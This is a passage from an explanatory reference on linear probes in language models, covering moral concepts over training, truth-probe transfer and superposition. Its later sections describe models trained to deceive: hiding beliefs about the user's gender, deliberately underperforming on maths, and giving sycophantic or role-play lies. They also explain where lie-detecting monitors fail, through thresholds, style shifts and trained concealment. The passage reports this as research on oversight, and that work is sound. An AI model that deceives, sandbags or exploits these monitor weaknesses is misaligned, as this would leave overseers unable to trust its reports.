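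For example, the probe for the four invented sentences at the start of this reference doubled the first activation and gave scores of 3, −3, 1 and −1. Noise of size σ in the activations therefore becomes noise of size 2σ in the score. The sentences that scored 1 and −1 change sides with less noise than the other two. Average accuracy falls to 60 per cent when σ is about 3.9. Reblitz-Richardson's measure would give 10, the first noise level on his list above 3.9, so it is coarse.

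The example also reveals a flaw in the measure, because critical noise grows with the size of the activations even when the classes are no better separated. If all the activations were ten times larger, the critical noise would be 39 instead of 3.9. Real layers do differ in scale, and in OLMo-2 1B the typical size of an activation (its root mean square) grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones.

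Before he corrected for this, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while accuracy hardly moved. The late layers tolerated almost 15 times as much noise as the early ones at step 10,000, and 7 times as much at the end. He then rescaled every layer's activations to the same typical size, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The late layers now tolerated only about twice as much noise as the early ones, and he doesn't claim that even this difference is real. Average critical noise was nearly flat, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

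The correction removes much of the reason for using fragility to follow training. Fragility was supposed to show changes that don't appear in accuracy, but after the correction it levels off at about the same time as accuracy. For moral words, neither measure gives good evidence that the concept became clearer between 8 billion and 76 billion tokens. The context pairs are slightly more promising because their corrected critical noise rose from 4.1 to 5.9 after accuracy levelled off, though Reblitz-Richardson treats this as flat too.

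### Equal accuracy, different robustness

Fragility is more useful for comparing the same layer in models that have had different training. Reblitz-Richardson further trained separate copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fairy tales and fables, on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on writing by Darwin as a control. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps on about 2 million tokens, a thousandth of what the original model had processed by step 1,000.

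In their best layers, the moral-word probes were 74 per cent accurate for the version trained on fairy tales and 75 per cent for those trained on Darwin and on moral statements. The starting checkpoint had reached about 80 per cent, so training on a small amount of moral text did not make moral words easier to detect. Average critical noise was lowest for the version trained on moral statements, at 5.6, compared with 7.4 for the fairy tales and 6.9 for Darwin. The statements all followed a few templates, which the model memorised. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this left the probe relying on narrow patterns that a little noise can disrupt.

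The version trained on moral statements also had activations about 10 per cent smaller than the others, so he repeated the analysis, correcting for size and replacing the coarse list with an exact calculation. That version was still the most fragile, at 1.37 against 1.75 and 1.87. Its difference from the fairy-tale version was only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.01 to 0.91. Two models with equally accurate probes can therefore differ in robustness, but the difference in this experiment was small.

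### The 7-billion-parameter model

Reblitz-Richardson also ran the moral-word probes on 20 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, covering 1.4 million steps, and measured fragility at five of them. By the middle of training, many layers were close to 100 per cent accurate. Average critical noise rose from 2.9 in the untrained model to 5.3 at step 353,000 and 6.2 at the end, whereas in the smaller model it fell after an early peak. These figures aren't enough to conclude that moral concepts grow more robust in larger models, because he didn't correct them for activation size and his measurements of the smaller model stop at step 36,000, long before the second of the five on the larger one.

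Comparing when the models learn the distinction would be more interesting, because it would show whether a larger model needs less text to learn it. The 20 checkpoints are too far apart for this comparison, at about 74,000 steps on average, because the smaller model needed only 4,000 steps to learn the distinction.

He hasn't run the context pairs on the larger model either, and that is the most important missing result. In the small model, accuracy on both moral context and grammar levelled off at 77 per cent. That could be the most a 1-billion-parameter model can represent, or the method could be the limit, because it averages the activations over all the words in a sentence and so loses much of the information about their order. If accuracy on moral context rose in a larger model while accuracy on grammar stayed the same, the small model's size would be the more likely cause of the limit.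 This would be direct evidence that size makes a moral distinction easier to find, on a test with plenty of room to improve.

### Why some distinctions come later

A study of truth suggests why a model might learn words before it learns their combined meaning. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers on artificial sequences that each made two factual claims. In 99 per cent of the sequences both claims were correct, and in the rest both were random. The models memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but a probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about batch 7,500, when the separation appeared abruptly.

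The delay makes sense given what the models had to predict. If the first statement in a sequence is false, the second will be too, so a model that tracks truth can predict the second better. But it can't detect that the first is false until it has memorised the correct fact. When Ravfogel and colleagues made false sequences rarer, the separation appeared later, and without any false sequences it never appeared. They found a related effect in the much larger Llama-3-8B, where the probability of the correct answer to a factual question was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

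Moral context may follow the same pattern. Text about a lie told to humiliate someone continues differently from text about a lie told to protect them, so the distinction helps a model predict text, but only after it has learned what lying, humiliating and protecting are. Nobody has tested this explanation on moral concepts.

How often something appears in the training data matters too. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen factual relations, such as that between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they looked for a single linear formula that turns the model's activations for the first item into those for the second. They tested the formula by using it to edit the activations, for example so that a model that normally answers "trumpet" when asked what Miles Davis played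 would answer "guitar" instead. They also counted how often the two items appeared together in the training data.

The share of successful edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's pairs had appeared together in training. Edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time once that count averaged about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made no difference. This suggests that further training makes a relation easier to read because it supplies more examples. Larger models seem to need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to be sure about the effect of size.

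A model can also give correct answers about facts that aren't readable in this form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but only 44 per cent of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

Moral concepts are harder to count than facts. Merullo and colleagues studied only facts because a fact links two specific words, whereas a story can be about fairness without using the word. Still, a rough calculation shows why moral vocabulary becomes readable so early. A word that occurs once in every million tokens would appear about 2,100 times in the first 1,000 steps of training OLMo-2 1B. If moral concepts have thresholds of their own, then cruelty and betrayal, which are common in fiction and news, should become readable long before concerns people seldom write about, such as insect welfare.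 More training text could keep making these rarer concepts easier to read long after probes for common ones have stopped improving.

### What assistant training changes

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that all the moral foundations it studied were already readable to some degree in the base models, so this later training didn't create them. The extra training did change how clearly they could be read, which the paper measures as the gap, in standard deviations, between the scores of moral and non-moral Reddit posts. It widened the gap by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but narrowed it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34.

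Some of these losses may not be real. The comparison uses the layer where the base model's gap was widest, so a concept that became clearer in a different layer would count as having faded. A measure that covers all the layers gives a more favourable result for Llama. The moral directions pointed the wrong way in a quarter to a third of the base models' layers, but in only 3 to 4 per cent after assistant training. That change is larger than the difference between the two sizes of base model, so in this family assistant training did more than size to make the moral directions consistent.

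The model's representation of truth changes much less. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to the assistant version. On six sets of statements, these probes scored within 4 percentage points of probes trained on the assistant itself, and on three of the sets they were more accurate. Wu and Wei also found lower errors on assistant models. Together, these results suggest that the assistant keeps the base model's truth direction and perhaps sharpens it, as Harry Law's view would predict.

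Refusal is different, in that a direction taken from the base model has little effect on the assistant model's refusals. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, choosing the layer and token where the resulting direction had the most control over refusals. The assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B normally refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. It refused 1 per cent when they removed its own refusal direction from its activations, but 95 per cent when they removed the base model's direction instead.

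Refusing is a behaviour, so a model could keep its concept of harm while learning a new response to it. But Du and colleagues computed both refusal directions by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, as many harm probes do. A safety team that trains a harm probe on a base model should therefore test it again on the assistant, though a truth probe would probably still work.

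## Whether a probe keeps working in new settings

A safety team would train a probe on text that people have labelled and then run it on unlabelled text, so the probe has to transfer. Low error on more text like the training data doesn't guarantee that it will. Even Wu and Wei's truth-judgement law is based on short statements from a single database.

Most research on transfer concerns truth and honesty, because facts are easy to check and restate in many forms. Most of these researchers count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. If a large model has one general concept of truth, a probe trained on geography should also work on arithmetic, but if it has many local concepts, someone has to collect labels for every subject.

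### Opposite directions

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on LLaMA-2's internal representations of statements that compare two numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion version, both kinds separated along a shared direction.

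Opposite directions are worse for transfer than unrelated ones. Suppose one activation is positive when the first number is the bigger one, and a weaker activation is positive when the statement is true. These values are invented:

| Statement | Label | h | Score, trained on "larger than" | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 is larger than 54. | true | (2, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| 54 is larger than 61. | false | (−2, −1) | −10 | −2 |
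| 61 is smaller than 54. | false | (2, −1) | 6 | −2 |
| 54 is smaller than 61. | true | (−2, 1) | −6 | 2 |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the two "larger than" statements has weights (4, 2), so it mostly detects whether the first number is bigger. On the "smaller than" statements, it ranks the false one above the true one, and its AUROC drops from 1 to 0. A probe at right angles to the correct direction would have scored 0.5. Reversing the probe's sign would fix it, but we would need labelled examples from the new setting to know the sign was wrong.

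The model in this example does represent truth, and a probe trained on all four statements finds it because the other activation cancels in the subtraction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, training on statements together with their opposites also improved transfer. With a larger model, a probe might transfer without the opposite statements. If the truth activation were 5 and −5 instead of 1 and −1, the probe trained only on "larger than" would have weights (4, 10) and would rank all four statements correctly. So the shared direction at 70 billion parameters may mean that the truth activation grew relative to other activations, not that models began representing truth at that size. PCA can't distinguish these two possibilities because it shows only the directions along which activations vary most.

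Negation causes the same problem. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it is not, so a probe that detects association gives the wrong answer on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in later layers, and the same as it later still.

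Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the negation test on more models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the same facts with "not" added. In Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than guessing on any topic. They did better than guessing on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the assistant version of that model. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as better than guessing, however small the margin.

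These results fit the idea that models represent truth more generally as they improve, but parameter count explains only part of the improvement. Probes succeeded on four more topics in Llama-3.1-8B than in Llama-2-7B, which is about the same size, but moving from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama-3.1 added only one more. Bao and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a baseline that Wu and Wei's study lacked. On statements about animals, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 for the untrained copy and 1.0 for the trained model, so the architecture alone provided almost no usable information, at least in this model.

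### One general direction or several local ones

By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that probes mostly failed to transfer between different kinds of questions. The paper tested probes trained to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven sets of questions that included general knowledge, biology and maths word problems. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Probes did transfer between similar sets, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions. Training on six sets at once didn't fix the poor performance on the seventh, and neither did a more complex probe with 16 specialised parts.

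"Orthogonal" overstates the geometry. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5 (an angle above 60 degrees), but two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. More importantly, the correctness of an answer differs from the truth of a statement. A model that makes an arithmetic error may not represent its answer as false, so the probe has to rely on signs of difficulty, which plausibly differ between maths and biology. All three models are also small, so the study can't show whether the directions become more similar with scale.

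Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Working mainly with the assistant Llama-3.3-70B, they built sets of statements about five kinds of truth: true by definition, true of the world, true by logic, true within a work of fiction, and ethically acceptable. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, which is good evidence that they found something general. But the ethical statements come from the ETHICS dataset, where "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true because the behaviour is acceptable. A direction that separates both facts from falsehoods and decent acts from indecent ones may represent something broader than truth, such as whether a sentence is right in some sense.

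The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROC of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after the user claimed a relevant degree and proposed a wrong answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, but some switches may be sincere, since deferring to a person with a doctorate in mathematics is often reasonable. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a *true* statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements. Because the training labels were reversed, a probe that tracked truth should score below 0.5.

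A probe trained on all the sets together worked well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists which narrower training fails to find, but the probe may instead combine several directions that each work on only some of the sets. Suppose a model stores truth about maths along one activation and truth about history along another. A probe with weights (1, 1) works on both subjects, because only one of the two activations changes with truth in each, but it would be useless for biology. Azizian and colleagues found something like this when adding up their seven separately trained probes gave about the same accuracy as training one probe on all seven sets.

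For monitoring, a direction counts as general only if it works in a setting left out of its training. By that standard, a 70-billion-parameter model has a fairly general direction for the truth of plain statements but not for honesty. Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result without using probes. They had open models tell lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, so the poor generalization can't be due only to the simplicity of linear probes.

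Ying and colleagues also compared how well probes detect sycophantic lies in models of different sizes. In the base versions of both the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74. In the assistant versions, it was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. A ninefold increase in size made almost no difference, while assistant training made transfer clearly worse. Under the near-miss objection, scale should not help here, because the true answer differs from the one that pleases the user.

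### Drift within a conversation

A probe can also stop working partway through a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the assistant version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions, wrote in each possible answer, and trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate factual answers from false ones.

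In the first test, the user declared that it was opposite day, and two questions followed with deliberately wrong answers. After this exchange, the probe ranked false answers to new science questions above correct ones. A direction for ethics, trained the same way on questions about right and wrong, also reversed its ranking.

The probe might have learned which answer was appropriate at that moment instead of which was factual. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples with the correct labels, so that opposite day no longer caused errors. They then replayed longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in another it moves from the spiritual power of chakras to describing itself as a god. The new probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed the ranking on questions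 about each conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. When they wrote an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story supposedly written by the model at the user's request had much less effect. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also followed whichever persona the prompt set up. A probe that tracks the current role is still a poor lie detector, because it is most likely to fail in conversations where the model has started to mislead someone.

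The drift was greater in larger models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. If so, the drift is a side effect of an ability that tends to improve with scale, and we should expect more of it in stronger models. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only three model sizes and two conversations. A check on Qwen3 14B reproduced only the opposite-day result, because that model couldn't reliably answer the harder questions to begin with.

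### Prompted lies in 31 models

The broadest test of scale is by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested lie detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion parameters to about a trillion. Two of the four detectors are probes:

- **The Apollo probe** reads activations while the model gives its answer. It follows a design from the safety lab Apollo Research and learns from statements that a model completes under honest or dishonest instructions.
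- **The Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- **The chain-of-thought judge** is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation along with any reasoning the first model wrote before it answered.

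To elicit lies, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt encouraged it to lie. They then asked each question twice more, once with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and once with one of 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged. This gave about 5,000 examples. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

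All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that a more capable model always gave a higher score. But Cooney and colleagues measured capability by an index of benchmark results, not by parameters. Comparing sizes within a family gives a less tidy picture, as these figures from their results show:

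| Family | Parameters | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B, 27B, 35B, 122B | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B, 27B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 | 2B, 4B, 26B, 31B | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68 |

In Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improved with each increase in model size, but the Did-You-Lie probe scored lower on the largest model than on the smallest. In Qwen3.5, the Apollo probe also scored lower on the largest model than on the smallest. Some of these models use only part of their parameters for each token (one uses 10 billion of its 122 billion), so total size may be the wrong measure for them. Moving to a newer generation made a larger and more consistent difference than increasing size. At 4 billion parameters, the Apollo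 probe scored 0.64 on Qwen3 and 0.89 on Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 score is higher than the probe's 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and the highest capability score of the 31 models.

The trend may have causes other than a clearer concept of lying. The judge did little better than chance on Llama-3.3-70B and the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. The correlation between its accuracy and model capability therefore partly reflects which models do so. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a role-play prompt can lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie and the label is wrong. If weaker models do this more often, part of the apparent improvement comes from more accurate labels for stronger models. Still, four quite different detectors improved with capability on the same data, so lies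 told on request are probably easier to detect in more capable models.

### Good rankings and missed lies

A monitor has to raise an alarm at some threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a useful threshold exists. In *AgentDecept*, a 2026 benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 57 per cent of the cases. With it set to flag 1 per cent, the probe caught only 19 per cent.

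An earlier result also looked better than it was because of how its threshold was set. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the probe that Cooney and colleagues call Apollo, and reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens although the probe scores each response by its average. With the threshold set from whole responses, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. Another replication, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), got 86.7 per cent and an AUROC of 0.963. The probe ranks these lies above honest responses well in either case, but the share it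 catches depends heavily on how the threshold is set.

### Style and wording

Larger models seemed to do worse on a different measure of transfer. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. When Kumar changed the style of the text, the probes' performance fell sharply, and the drop appeared worse in larger models.

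But the probes' training data caused the drop. Kumar retrained the probes for the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models on text in several styles and tested them on styles left out of training. Average AUROC recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983. Both models contained the information, but the original probes had relied on something that changed with style. This fits the worry that a richer model has more features that a probe can use to fit narrow training data perfectly. It also suggests training probes on varied examples, which helped as much at 27 billion parameters as at 4 billion.

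The remedy works less well when the new setting involves a different kind of lie. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) concludes that organisations should train specialised probes for the kinds of deception they worry about, because the kinds differ too much for one detector. When Cooney and colleagues gave the Apollo probe the more varied training data from that work, its median balanced accuracy across the 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that giving detectors access to more of a model's layers did not always help on unseen kinds of lie either, based on detectors trained on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

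In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined a case where wording misleads a probe. They tested a direction that other researchers had built from role-play by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from those in deceptive ones. The direction had transferred well in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but in Llama-3.3-70B it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on one dataset, with an AUROC of 0.148.

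Scale may not explain that failure, because the type of lie and the layer had also changed. The dataset consists of lies about knowledge, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered before, and the earlier study had no lies of this kind. The choice of layer also affects the score, since the same direction scored 0.593 at the model's middle layer.

Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials such as "I do not know the answer", while most of the honest replies are not. A rule that flags every denial as a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with identical wording, some lies and some honest. Three versions of the role-play direction scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on these, which is within the normal range for 1,000 random directions, since that range extends up to 0.733.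 A direction built to detect whether the model knew the answer did slightly better, at 0.793.

Their results on other models don't consistently improve with size. They extended the role-play direction with ten new roles. Its AUROC, averaged over several kinds of lie, was 0.90 on both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 0.76 on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and 0.44 on Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the four. They suspected Qwen had played the roles badly, but the direction still failed after they got the model to stay in character far more often.

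### Models trained to keep a secret

Lies told on request may be a poor guide to the lies that matter most, which would come from a model that acquired a hidden aim during training. To get closer to this case, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, using two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and seven kinds of behaviour. One version deliberately does badly at maths questions in English, another invents academic citations, and two others believe the user is a woman or a man but deny knowing the user's gender.

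The researchers first wrote instructions that described the behaviour and collected the model's responses to them, which another model lightly edited. Then they removed the instructions and trained the model on the responses, including its written reasoning. The trained model behaves as if the instructions were still there. For example, the version trained to treat the user as a woman chooses the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the gender and should deny knowing it, then answers that it has no information.

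The detectors that don't read this reasoning did much worse than on prompted lies in the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

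The balanced accuracies are medians. Both probes still scored lies higher than honest answers much more often than not, so part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set it on ordinary requests, and it no longer fitted. A team could adjust the threshold using labelled lies from the new setting, but such labels would rarely be available.

Training may explain only some of the detectors' failures. Cooney and colleagues also tested the detectors on an untrained copy of the model that was given the instructions about the user's gender in its prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector were already at chance on this copy, so they fail on this type of lie even when it is prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its drop in performance on the trained model does seem to come from the training.

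The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, far above the other methods. But the judge reads the model's written reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had kept only the examples in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief.

### Why verifying a belief is circular

Cooney and colleagues filtered the examples this way because a lie detector needs a test set of real lies. Suppose we train a model to say that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief involved. The words are the same in all three cases, so to label the example we have to find out what the model believes, which is what the lie detector we wanted to test is supposed to do.

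The only way to find lies for the test set is to use another method we already trust, such as reading the model's reasoning. The test set then contains only lies that this method can detect. A probe may do well on them and still miss lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, which are the ones we would most want it to catch.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a probe finds no lie in one of these models, there may have been none to find. Many of the models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, it said it had them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, compared with at most 2.5 per cent for the two Qwen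 models.

Cooney and colleagues checked whether their models held the beliefs more widely by using questions that depend on the belief without asking about it, like the French translation. The two generations of Qwen used the hidden belief about gender in 60 and 78 per cent of such cases, and the models that hid their maths ability reasoned about hiding it on 94 per cent of new questions. This is reasonable evidence of a belief, but it depends on signs an outsider can see.

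They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector can add useful evidence to an audit alongside other methods, which remains plausible given the remaining signal in the Did-You-Lie probe. The stronger hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as being at least 95 per cent sure that it does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider this far out of reach. Even without any trained deception, the best single-layer detector on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

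Scale could make the stronger hope more or less realistic, but nobody has measured which. The upward trend across 31 models covers only prompted lies, and all 13 models trained to lie have 27 billion parameters. Training the same secrets into a family of models from 2 billion parameters upwards would show whether the gap between prompted and trained lies narrows with size. The comparison would be fair only if researchers could verify what the models believe equally well at every size. This may be difficult because a model that is better at concealment may also reveal less in the reasoning researchers use to verify its beliefs.

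## Whether concepts become concentrated or spread out as models grow

A probe can accurately detect a concept without showing how much of the model represents it. One neuron might represent a model's concept of harm, or thousands might each contribute a little. Anyone who wants to edit or delete the concept needs to know which, because deleting one copy achieves little if the model has a thousand. Wentworth and Olah both expected better models to have more localised concepts, while Neel Nanda's experience with language models suggested the opposite.

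### Four kinds of place

A concept could have a location in any of these senses:

- **Neuron:** one of the numbers that a layer's feed-forward step computes before it adds its output to the activations.
- **Direction:** a weighted sum of activations, which is what a linear probe reads.
- **Layer:** a stage of the computation.
- **Curved region:** a bent line or surface in activation space, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week.

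A concept can spread over many neurons and still lie along one direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Harmful content raises both activations by 1, while a medical topic raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Each neuron responds to both subjects, so neither alone reliably detects harm. But their sum is 2 for any harmful text and 0 for any harmless one, whether or not the text is medical, so a probe with weights (1, 1) can detect harm perfectly.

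The two directions in this example are at right angles, so the example doesn't require superposition, which means storing more concepts than the model has dimensions. A neuron may respond to unrelated things only because the directions don't line up with the neurons, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlap between directions.

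### Why width can make reading cleaner

With more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the overlap causes interference. Let h be the sum of the directions wᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength fᵢ of its concept in the text. If we read concept j along its own direction, we get

wⱼ·h = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over every other concept i

The first term is the signal we want, and the sum is interference. Each wᵢ·wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. For random directions in d dimensions, its typical size is about 1/√d, which is 0.031 at 1,024 dimensions and 0.011 at 8,192.

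Suppose a text activates 50 other concepts, each with strength 1. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the total interference is typically √(50/d), or 0.22 at 1,024 dimensions and 0.08 at 8,192. If we count the concept as present whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, we will make a mistake about 1 per cent of the time in the narrower model and almost never in the wider one.

The interference depends on how many concepts are active at once, not on how many the model stores. The wider model could store a hundred times as many concepts and still give cleaner readings, as long as each text activated fewer than eight times as many. So scale could make a concept easier to read while making the model more crowded.

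The calculation assumes that the contributions partly cancel. If all 50 had the same sign, the interference would be 1.6 in the narrower model and 0.55 in the wider one, enough to cause a mistake in both. Shi and colleagues report that a linear decoder that must work for every combination of active concepts needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active concepts. A decoder that makes use of the fact that few concepts are active needs a width roughly proportional to that number.

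The calculation also assumes that concepts have random directions, but the directions of related concepts aren't random. The six moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-2 1B overlap about twelve times as much as random directions typically would at that width. They overlap almost as much in the 7-billion-parameter model, although it is twice as wide. Extra width should therefore help more to separate unrelated concepts, such as harm and French grammar, than related ones, such as care and fairness.

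*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives evidence that interference matters in practice. The researchers trained toy networks to compress a long list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the networks stored every feature in overlapping directions, the squared overlaps and the reconstruction error both fell in inverse proportion to width. Four families of open language models fitted the same pattern. The paper's argument is mainly about how models represent a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so it may not apply to moral concepts.

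A narrow model may also leave some concepts out entirely. In a similar toy network, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found a critical width below which only some features get a direction. Above that width, every feature gets a direction, and frequent features take up more of the space. If language models behave like this, a wider model could gain a readable concept of something people seldom write about, while common concepts such as cruelty would become only a little cleaner.

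### Neurons that appear, split or stay the same

The best-known study of concentration and model size is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). It used sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to a small number k of neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. The study tested more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

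On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend varied by type of feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated, and some had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Features for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest text features were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that splitting explains some of the exceptions. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters. A larger model has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online posts written in capitals for emphasis, and then no single neuron detects capitals in general. Harm could split in the same way. If a large model had separate neurons for injury, insult and fraud, a one-neuron probe for harm would do worse on it than on a small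 model, even though the large model would represent harm in more detail. An ordinary linear probe could still combine the activations of all three neurons.

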